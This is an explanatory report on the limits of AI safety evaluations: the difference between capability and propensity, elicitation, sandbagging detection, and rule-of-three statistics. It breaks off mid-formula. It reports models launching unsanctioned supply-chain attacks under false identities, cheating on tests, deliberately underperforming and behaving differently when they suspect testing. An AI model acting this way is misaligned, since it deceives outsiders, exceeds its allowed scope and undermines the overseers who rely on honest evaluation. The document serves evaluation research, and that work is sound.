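# Why tests can demonstrate a dangerous AI capability but struggle to rule out a dangerous propensity

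## What is the difference between a dangerous capability and a dangerous propensity?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before and after release, and some governments now run their own tests. These planned tests, called *evaluations*, can examine either of two properties that are easy to confuse. *Capability* is what a model can do when it, or the person using it, tries. *Propensity* is how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions when nothing forces it to.

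A model can have a capability without the matching propensity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that knows how to teach somebody to develop a biological weapon but refrains from doing so. Their definition of a capability is slightly stricter than the one above. It requires that the model would *usually* succeed if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions, so a single lucky success would not count. They also expect propensities to matter more over time, because models will become capable of more dangerous acts.

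This report uses three propensities as examples. Deception means leading people to believe something false, for instance about what the model has done. Resistance to shutdown means acting to stop people from switching a system off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count tolerance of shutdown as part of *corrigibility*, the degree to which a system tolerates or assists attempts to correct it. Unauthorized action means going beyond the limits a user or developer has set.

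Almost any current model can write a convincing lie, if only because users ask for fiction. That skill is a poor guide to whether the model will lie unasked to the people it works for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model in one analysis had sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as the models became more capable.

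Testing for either a capability or a propensity takes some effort to bring the behaviour out. This effort is called *elicitation*, and it may consist of prompting, extra tools, further training or the choice of the situation in which to put the model. To find out whether a model can write malicious software, a tester should ask for it outright, switch off the safeguards and allow plenty of time. To find out whether the model would attack a stranger's computer unasked, a tester cannot ask for the attack, because compliance would show only obedience and skill. The tester can instead vary the situation. If the behaviour does not occur, the tester has a *null result*.

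Such results matter most where someone has set a *red line*, a limit on what an AI system may do, or be able to do, that triggers a fixed response when crossed. OpenAI has something close to one for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Both conditions concern capability. A rule that no model may copy itself to an outside server without permission would be a red line on conduct, and knowing that a model will obey it requires knowing the model's propensities.

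### A propensity measured as a rate

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, AI agents (models that work through a task over many steps, using tools) took unauthorized action against real people and organisations that had no part in the exercise. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of them. It then built a fully simulated evaluation of this kind of conduct and gave it to GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model publicly. AISI announced the result on 28 September 2026.

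The technical report *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that gave the model a hard hacking exercise, such as breaking into a named machine to read a hidden file. The instructions listed the networks the model could attack. The public internet was not on the list, but the connection to it appeared to be open by accident. In most scenarios, the model started with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the same exercise. An automated pipeline wrote 100 scenarios, using guidance on situations likely to elicit unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, and the testers ran each one five times. Another AI model simulated the reply to every command, so the tested model could not reach any real system. The testers also turned off OpenAI's filters meant to block cyberattacks.

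The testers were looking for a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the target uses. Here the software belonged to outside volunteers, who were also simulated. In a typical bad run, Astra traced part of the target to a public open-source project, researched its maintainer, and wrote and tested malicious code. It then opened an account under a false identity and asked the maintainer to accept a change whose description hid its purpose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The still older GPT-5.5, which the testers ran on fewer scenarios, never did.

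These runs show that Astra is capable of choosing a suitable project, writing the code and composing the deception around it. They don't show whether the attack would have worked, because a language model played the maintainers and the websites, and real ones may be harder to fool. The percentages also can't be used to rank the models by skill, since nobody had told any of them to attempt the attack.

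That same fact makes the result informative about propensity. Automated graders and human reviewers checked the runs, and Souly and colleagues concluded that nothing in the prompts had encouraged the attack. For the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing, they then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The added sentence lowered Astra's propensity to attack without changing its hacking ability.

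So the 29.2% describes the model under those conditions, and does not mean that Astra attacks somebody in three out of ten working sessions. The figure may be too low even for these scenarios, because runs often ended while the model was still struggling to open its fake account. It may be too high as a guide to real exercises, because Astra often remarked in its written reasoning that parts of the environment looked simulated, and sometimes gave this as a justification for going ahead. Souly and colleagues still regard the behaviour as concerning, partly because Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

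OpenAI's own tests, however, favoured Astra. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions or get around controls. Both sets of findings can be true, because a model may behave better than its predecessor on ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking exercise with an open internet connection. Neither set of tests supports calling one model "better behaved" than another without naming the conditions.

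A rate of zero is even harder to interpret. A follow-up paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports results on eight models. Astra's rate was 32% and Sol's was 7%, close to the September figures, while Mythos 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, reached 60%. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver malicious code. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mainly that it saw no workable way to carry out the attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's zero may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity or skill, and it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5's zero looks like restraint, but the researchers could not confidently credit the newer Anthropic models' lower rates to better alignment, because those models also suspected more often that they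 were in an alignment test.

### What one case can settle

If a model sometimes does a forbidden thing without being forced, then the probability of that behavior is above zero in at least one situation the model might meet, and one observed case is enough to prove this. The claim that the model never does it means that the probability is zero in every such situation. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and tests that find no cases cannot prove it unless they cover every situation.

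A measured rate such as 29.2% is an average of *p(s)* over the scenarios in the test, and it does not determine *p(s)* in other scenarios. Even in a tested scenario where the behaviour never appeared, *p(s)* may be above zero, because a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs will usually not appear in five.

Programmers have long faced this problem. Around 1970, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. A program that gives the right answer on a thousand inputs may still fail on the next one. Dijkstra proposed proving mathematically that a program was correct, rather than relying on a sample of its behaviour. This is not currently possible for large AI models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that researchers do not understand the internals of these models well enough to use them to evaluate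 safety rigorously, which leaves behaviour as practically the only useful evidence.

Claims about capability have the same two forms, but they concern ways of trying instead of situations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI simulated a company's well-defended network, planted no route into it, and told each model to take administrative control. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every one. One success would have been enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this, and 12 out of 12 is enough for the stricter claim that it *usually* can. The successes establish these claims only for the test network, which was small and had no human defenders. Sol's failures are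 weaker evidence, because a larger budget, better tools or human guidance might have changed the outcome. AISI describes its results as a minimum of what the models can do.

| Claim about a model | Form of the claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It has the capability | Existence: some way of trying succeeds | One verified success, or repeated successes if the claim is that it succeeds reliably |
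| It lacks the capability | Universal: no way of trying succeeds | Failure under every prompt, tool, budget and form of further training that anyone could bring to bear |
| It has the propensity | Existence: in some situation it does this unforced | One unforced occurrence; repeated runs under stated conditions then give a rate |
| It lacks the propensity | Universal: in no situation does it do this unforced | No occurrence in any situation the model will meet, including those that no tester has imagined |

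The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability and the claim that it lacks a dangerous propensity are both universal, so no finite set of tests strictly proves either of them. A developer can make a weaker claim instead, for instance that a model takes unauthorized action less than once in a million tasks. The developer then does not have to show that the probability is exactly zero, but still has to know which tasks the million will contain.

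The claim that a model will not do something dangerous is harder to support than the claim that it cannot, even though the two have the same logical form. The difference is in what a tester can do after a test finds nothing. A tester who fails to get a working cyberattack out of a model can add tools, time and training until further effort stops helping. Each addition makes a hidden ability less likely, unless the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A tester who has seen no unauthorized action has no equally simple next step, because a propensity exists only relative to conditions, and pressing the model harder changes those conditions.

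## What do success and failure on a capability test prove?

A model that completes a task in a test has shown that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a *lower bound* on the model's capability. Let *q(e)* be the chance that the model succeeds at a task when somebody uses elicitation method *e*, where a method is one combination of prompt, tools, budget and further training. The model's capability is the largest value of *q(e)* over all the methods anyone could use. A tester tries only some of them, so, leaving aside luck in small samples, the tester's best score cannot be higher than the model's capability, and trying another method can raise that score but never lower it.

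Even when a model solves forty test problems, concluding that it can solve similar ones requires assuming that it did more than recall memorized answers. A program that stored only the test questions and their answers would get full marks and then fail every other question. A language model can come close to this if its training data contained the test questions and answers. Testers can make the assumption safer by using unpublished tasks. It is also fairly safe when the task is to break into an unfamiliar network, because the model has to react to whatever it finds there.

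How far the skill extends beyond the test is harder to judge. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. The result predicts well how the model will do on other questions from that set, but the problems in real attacks don't come from it. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over one of the simulated company networks that AISI uses for testing, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The institute added that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones. A test can also understate a capability, because an attacker may find an approach that the testers never tried.

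### Why a failure sets no upper bound

According to Barnett and Thiergart, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. Their main example is buffer overflows, bugs in which input spills past the memory reserved for it, sometimes letting an attacker take control. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of these bugs. The Naptime project then put the same model in a better *scaffold*, the software around a model that feeds it input, runs its tools and keeps its records. GPT-4 Turbo now exploited 71% of the bugs on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the original 5% was not the model's limit.

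That example is old, but better models have not closed the gap. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its deliberately plain official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record of a game grew too long, also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text.

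OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, later found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best result as 62.7% in the plain scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's memory features. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The better scaffold was also cheaper to run, so a larger budget does not explain the difference. ARC Prize still reports the plain result because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. A safety tester should care more about the higher score, since someone who wants to misuse a model can use whatever set-up works best.

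Hacking tests have the same problem as puzzle games. AISI and the security firm Irregular each varied the budget on a private set of hacking tasks. AISI measured its budget in *tokens*, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Larger budgets produced more successes for every generation of model, and newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that in a wider AISI study of seven benchmarks, more computing time raised success rates by up to 25 percent.

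AISI's explanation for this pattern is that each task seems to need some minimum amount of work, and tasks that take human experts longer need more. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets the model complete some harder tasks, so the curve can keep rising smoothly without a plateau to show that the model has reached its limit. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on the simulated networks when it reached AISI's cap of 100 million tokens. AISI has checked this explanation only for cybersecurity and software engineering, and results vary a good deal around the trend.

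Published scores usually mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. To separate the two, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on the same tasks. If one team tests model A in its best scaffold and another tests model B in a different one, a gap between the scores may have little to do with the models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR found that, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation mattered much more than switching from one version of a model to another.

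Barnett and Thiergart describe another difficulty that more computing time would not remove. Language models can learn a skill from material in their input, without further training. A model that narrowly fails at each component of a dangerous task might therefore learn the missing skills while working on the whole task, and testing the components separately would not reveal this.

A failure is still evidence, and it is worth more the more effort the tester has made, provided that the model was trying.

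### When a model hides what it can do

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad et al., 2026) distinguishes two origins of sandbagging. People can make a model sandbag, for instance by training it to show a skill only when the input contains a password. A model can also start to underperform without instruction, because of goals or habits it picked up in training, and researchers have seen this in a few artificial settings. Most detection experiments use models that people made to sandbag, because the experimenters then know the right answer.

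The most thorough test so far of whether sandbagging can be detected is a contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), organised with staff from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people chose the tests and prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to mislead the other side. A blue team of similar size, which didn't know how the models had been made, had to judge which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

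The red team built its two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training a large open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to copy the answers of a much smaller one. Cedar did this on most tests unless a particular string appeared at the start of its input. Oak did it only on hacking exercises, where it underperformed when its list of tools was indented by the usual four spaces and worked at full strength when the list was indented by two.

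In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried many different prompts, and used probes, which are simple classifiers for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They got one model out of five right. They suspected all three honest models and said they were confident that only Cedar, which was sandbagging on almost everything, was fit for release. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The table shows the probability they assigned to sandbagging in each phase.

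| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, with a habit of double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest small model with inert layers that made it look large | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

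The blue team exposed Cedar with very little training. For each test, it trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly. Cedar's performance rose to its full level and beyond. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises, but when Taylor and colleagues tried it after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

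The same training also caused false alarms. It raised honest Baobab's score by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, which kept the blue team convinced that it was sandbagging, and raised an honest reference model's score by 10 points on a reasoning test. Most of the models jumped to nearly perfect play at noughts and crosses, but their computer opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. Testers can thus accidentally create a test that a look-up table could pass.

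The false alarms are a serious problem for a tester trying to decide whether a model is dishonest, but not for one trying to find out how dangerous it could be. If training raises an honest model's score by 10 points, the tester has a better estimate of its capability. Taylor and colleagues likewise found it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it, and recommend that developers train a model on examples of the test task before they trust a low score.

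They also warn against reading too much into the success. Skills may be easier to recover from a model that has learned to wait for a password than from one that underperforms for reasons of its own. Teaching the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing, and training on a different task from the one in question helped only against a broad sandbagger like Cedar. The contest involved one blue team and ten models, including a practice round, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate.

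Niyigaba and colleagues have since found another way to recover hidden performance. They tested four open models with instructions that asked for correct answers and with instructions that gave an incentive for wrong ones. They then switched off a small share of the models' *attention heads*, components that carry information between parts of the text, choosing those whose links to related heads had weakened most under sandbagging. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. But the method requires a comparison with the same model answering honestly, which a tester may not have if the model sandbags on its own initiative.

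### Why a model has to cooperate

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that if a model imitates a weaker one perfectly, no test of its behaviour could reveal the difference, and proves a more general result about what testers can learn from answers alone.

The proof starts with which differences a system can detect. Someone with normal colour vision can tell red cards from green ones, and can also pretend not to. Someone who can't see the difference can't fake seeing it, because they will respond to both cards the same way and get at least one wrong. Guessing at random doesn't help for long. If the person answers "red" with probability *r* whichever card is shown, the chance of being right about one red card and one green card is *r*(1 − *r*), which is at most a quarter. After *m* rounds with both cards, the chance of a perfect record is at most 1 in 4<sup>*m*</sup>, or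 about one in a thousand after five rounds.

The same holds for an AI model and the person or program that tests it. Good performance shows that the model can draw a distinction, such as between safe and exploitable code, but poor performance shows that it lacks this ability only if it was doing its best, which Mahran calls cooperation. A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, therefore has to assume cooperation if it relies on behaviour alone to show that the model lacks an ability. The tester's limits matter too. A grader who reads only final answers cannot establish that the model noticed a flaw in the reasoning, however many problems the grader sets.

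Mahran's theorem shows what is possible, not that any existing model can imitate a weaker one perfectly or tends to do so. A model would need to know in detail how the weaker one behaves. Drawing a distinction is also only one part of a skill. The proof covers a model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so changing the weights may still reveal a hidden skill. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to models' weights. When the instructions told a model to underperform, some amount of noise improved its score in all 17 pairings of model and benchmark. The noise apparently disrupted the sandbagging before it destroyed the skill. Training on a single example also got around Cedar's imitation by changing the model.

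### How developers argue that a capability is absent

Developers cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, but they can make a reasonable case that it does. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how such an *inability argument* could work for cyberattacks. Its example claim is that a model cannot raise a technical person with no hacking experience to the level of an apprentice hacker, who can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer first picks test exercises that need the same skills as such an attack. It then measures how novices and apprentices score without the model, and checks whether novices with the model still score below the apprentices. Finally, it must show that its testers did not underestimate the model, either because they made too little effort or because the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

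Testers rely heavily on fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep improving the prompts, the scaffold and the training until extra work brings little gain. Fine-tuning helps against ordinary lack of effort and against sandbagging, as the auditing contest later confirmed for Cedar. But a hostile government may have a private collection of software flaws, which would let it train the model on better examples than the developer has. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that nobody can train a model on examples of an attack that no human has yet thought of.

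Developers also have a point at which they can stop testing, because misuse requires a human attacker, whose skill and money are limited. If the developer's experts can't get the model to help with an attack, a less capable attacker probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle. The developer can give its testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if somebody steals the model's weights or the company publishes them, and even with the advantages, the testers might not match a hostile government. Barnett and Thiergart judged that the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of what the argument requires.

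Some companies have written the idea into their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates such rules, quotes one developer's commitment to fine-tune its models during testing and to account for the resources real attackers would have. The reviewers gave that part of the framework 75% and wanted the developer to specify which resources it was assuming.

Trends across models offer further support. If each model in a series has been somewhat better than the last, a much lower score from a new one should raise suspicion, and a sudden leap to a much more dangerous level would be surprising. The most common way to track hacking skill is a *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. On AISI's measure, which requires 80% reliability, two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview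 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded the earlier trend. AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress. Both models also completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite, so the tasks were too easy to show the limits of their skill.

Because each of these supports can fail, developers add a safety margin by setting the limit on test scores well below the level they consider dangerous, so that a moderate underestimate does no harm. Early company frameworks relied on a similar buffer for future models, on the assumption that testers would see milder warning signs before the dangerous skill appeared. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the signs will always come first, since a single improvement in training could produce the signs and the skill at once.

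Together these arguments can justify a limited conclusion, such as that a model available only through the company's own service will not help amateur hackers much in the coming months. They are much weaker when the hackers work for a government. Once a model passes the test, the developer can no longer use these arguments and has to rely on safeguards around the model or on evidence about how the model tends to behave.

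### What propensity tests lack

Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability can draw on fairly smooth capability trends, an adversary whose efforts testers can try to exceed, and the testers' ability to keep pushing for better performance. Testers have little of any of these when they study propensity.

Trends in propensities have so far been erratic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will attack unauthorised targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But in AISI's simulated supply-chain exercise, Astra attacked outsiders far more often than Sol. Nobody could predict the next model's behaviour from these results. Smoother trends may appear once testers repeat the same exercises over many generations of models. But small changes in how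 a company trains a model can greatly alter its habits, whereas its skills mostly accumulate.

To rule out misuse, a tester has to do better than the people who might misuse the model. When the worry is that the model will take unauthorized actions unprompted, there is no such opponent to beat. The tester instead has to anticipate every situation that ordinary users will create, and nobody can say when testing has covered enough of them. If the model itself has bad aims, the tester's position is even worse because, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, the model may be better at using its abilities than any tester is at drawing them out.

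A capability test aims to find the highest value of *q(e)*, so a better prompt or a stronger scaffold is always an improvement. A propensity test has no such target. A change of conditions may move the rate up or down, so extra effort has no clear direction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models' safety scores across formats and found that whether a format raised or lowered the score depended on the benchmark. On one test of bias, a model scored 90% with multiple-choice answers and 99% on the same questions without them. Neither score is the "fully elicited" one. To learn how the model will behave for users, a tester has to ask which format is closer to what users do.

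Suppose a tester has watched a model stay within its permitted targets in a thousand runs and decides to try harder. The tester might add a deadline, then a hint that nobody enforces the rules, and finally some training on examples of rule-breaking. Sooner or later the model will break a rule. These steps would be fair in a test of whether the model *could* attack an outside system, because an attacker could take them too. But this tester wanted to know what the model does when nobody pushes it. The deadline and the hint create new situations, which matter only if real users will create similar ones. The training produces a different model, and its behaviour is only weak evidence about the original.

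Capability tests that use fine-tuning face a similar objection, since the training may teach a skill instead of revealing one, as it did in noughts and crosses. This error is on the safe side, because overestimating the danger leads the developer to take more care than necessary. A propensity test that pushes too hard can also overestimate the danger, but it can underestimate it too. A heavy-handed scenario may let the model recognize that it is being tested, or may replace the ordinary situation in which it would have misbehaved.

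## How much does a test without misbehaviour say about rare misbehaviour?

Suppose a tester draws test situations at random from real use, and the model behaves in the test exactly as it would anywhere else. Both assumptions are generous, because users create situations that no tester thought of and models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Under these assumptions, the only remaining source of doubt is the number of runs, but that alone severely limits what a test without misbehaviour can show about rare misbehaviour.

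### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the model misbehaves in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A high *p* makes a long clean series very unlikely, so the tester can reject high values. By convention, the tester rejects every value of *p* that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

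(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

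| Clean runs | Exact upper bound on *p* | Rule of three | Misbehaviours a day still possible at 10 million runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | about 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.000999% | 0.001% | about 100 |

So 3,000 clean runs do not rule out 10,000 misbehaviours a day in a system that does 10 million runs a day. If the system misbehaved 1,000 times a day, *p* would be 0.01%, and a test of 3,000 runs would still find no misbehaviour about 74% of the time. The tester would need 30 million clean runs, or three days of the system's traffic, to bring the upper bound down to one misbehaviour a day.

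The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics article on events that have not yet occurred, warns that using the 95% bound in later calculations to be conservative may have the opposite effect. If a developer treated the bounds as rates, a model with 300 clean runs would look ten times as dangerous as one with 3,000, although neither has misbehaved. The developer might then keep an older, worse model in service only because it had been tested more.

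### Weighing a clean result against a failure

A developer often wants to choose between two definite possibilities, for instance whether a new model misbehaves as often as the old one or only half as often. The *likelihood ratio* measures how far a test result should move the developer from one to the other. It is the probability of the result if the worse possibility is true, divided by its probability if the better one is true. Write *p*<sub>u</sub> for the unsafe rate and *p*<sub>s</sub> for the safer one. For *n* clean runs the ratio is

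[(1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

The developer multiplies the odds on the unsafe rate by this ratio, so a ratio of 0.1 cuts those odds to a tenth of what they were. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is no evidence either way.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this to tests that send a model a fixed set of harmful requests. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Its main example compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on 520 requests, the size of a widely used public set called AdvBench. If the model never fails, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is (0.999/0.9995)<sup>520</sup>, or 0.77. A developer who began with a 50% belief in the higher rate would lower it to about 44%. If the model fails once, the ratio is 2 × (0.999/0.9995)<sup>519</sup>,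 or 1.54, because each request is twice as likely to fail at the higher rate. That would raise the developer's belief from 50% to about 61%.

The single failure changes the developer's confidence by only eleven percentage points because both rates being compared are above zero, so either could produce an occasional failure.

But Kaur also finds that when a harm is common, a clean result is strong evidence, stronger than a single failure. The table applies her formulas to 520 requests, comparing each rate with half that rate.

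| Higher rate | A clean result favours | One failure favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | the lower rate, by 13.7 to 1 | the lower rate, by 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.2% | the lower rate, by 1.7 to 1 | the higher rate, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1% | the lower rate, by 1.3 to 1 | the higher rate, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | the lower rate, by 1.03 to 1 | the higher rate, by 1.9 to 1 |

The two kinds of result carry equal weight when the higher rate is ln 2 / 520, or about 0.133%. Kaur calls this the *crossing rate*. It is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so a test of 100,000 requests would have a crossing rate of about 0.0007%.

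Her description of the upper region, that a clean sheet outweighs a single failure, can mislead, because a single failure there may also be evidence for the lower rate. In 520 requests, a model should fail about five times at a rate of 1% and two or three times at 0.5%. One failure is fewer than expected at either rate but closer to the number expected at 0.5%, so it favours the lower rate. A single failure counts against the model only below about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. So a clean result outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only between 0.13% and 0.27%. Still, a clean test of a few hundred requests is fairly good evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred tries.

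The same formula limits what a test can show about rare harms. Suppose a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials and wants a result without misbehaviour to at least halve the odds that the higher rate, *p*<sub>u</sub>, is the true one. For small rates the likelihood ratio is close to e<sup>−*n*(*p*<sub>u</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>)</sup>, so *n*(*p*<sub>u</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>) must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If *p*<sub>s</sub> is half of *p*<sub>u</sub>, then *p*<sub>u</sub> must be at least 1.4 in 100,000. If *p*<sub>u</sub> is lower, even 100,000 trials without misbehaviour reduce the odds by less than half.

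This limit depends partly on Kaur's choices. Comparing the higher rate with zero instead of with half of itself moves the limit only to 0.7 in 100,000, while asking for a hundredfold change in the odds instead of a twofold one moves it to about 9 in 100,000. The argument is weaker on the rates of real harms, which Kaur assumed. She does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm lies below the limit, but she says that if one does, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She acknowledges that the mathematics goes back to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

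A test can get past the limit if it separates safe models from unsafe ones better than a fixed list of requests does. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would multiply the odds that the model is safe by 9, as much as roughly 4,400 clean requests do in her main example. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. To learn these success rates, the tester needs reference models known to have the problem and others known not to, and these are hard to obtain for a rare propensity.

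### Runs that are not independent

Both calculations assume that each run is an independent sample. A tester who runs one scenario a hundred times learns a lot about that scenario and very little about the others.

AISI's supply-chain exercise for GPT-6 Astra had 100 scenarios with five runs each. Suppose that another model had no violations in the same exercise. Treating the 500 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its violation rate. If the scenario entirely determines what the model does, the four repeats add no information, and 100 runs give a bound of 3%. The appropriate bound lies between the two. Survey statisticians use a correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 500 runs count as about 167 independent runs, and the bound is roughly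 1.8%. Kaur points out that this correction is approximate, and that modelling the correlation directly is better when it is large.

Templates cause the same problem. If testers write 25 variations on each of a few themes, a correlation of 0.1 between results within a theme reduces the effective sample to about 29% of the number of tests. When a skilled attacker adapts each attempt to the one before, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, however many messages it contains. She thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse her method in their own favour is to count each message as a separate trial.

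*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, shows how the upper limit on an error rate depends on what is counted as a unit. Its experimenters tested how often their evaluator reported a signal where there was none. They saw no false signals in 20 independent components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Splitting the same data by operating regime produced 54 units, also without a false signal, and lowered the limit to 5.4%. They based their safety claim on the 20 components and treated the 54 units as descriptive, because the extra units came from the same components.

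A test also has to count the same unit as the claim it supports. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of bad responses. A reader can therefore calculate the share of risky prompts (about 1.2%), but not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

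### Graders that miss cases

Reading 300,000 transcripts by hand is impractical, so testers usually have another language model check them for misbehaviour. If this grader catches only a share *s* of the real cases, the chance that a run is not flagged is 1 − *sp* instead of 1 − *p*, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(*sn*) instead of 3/*n*. A grader that catches half of the cases therefore doubles the upper bound, so 3,000 runs without a flag are consistent with a rate as high as 0.2%.

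False alarms do different damage. Write *f* for the share of harmless runs that the grader flags by mistake. The overall share of flagged runs is then

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

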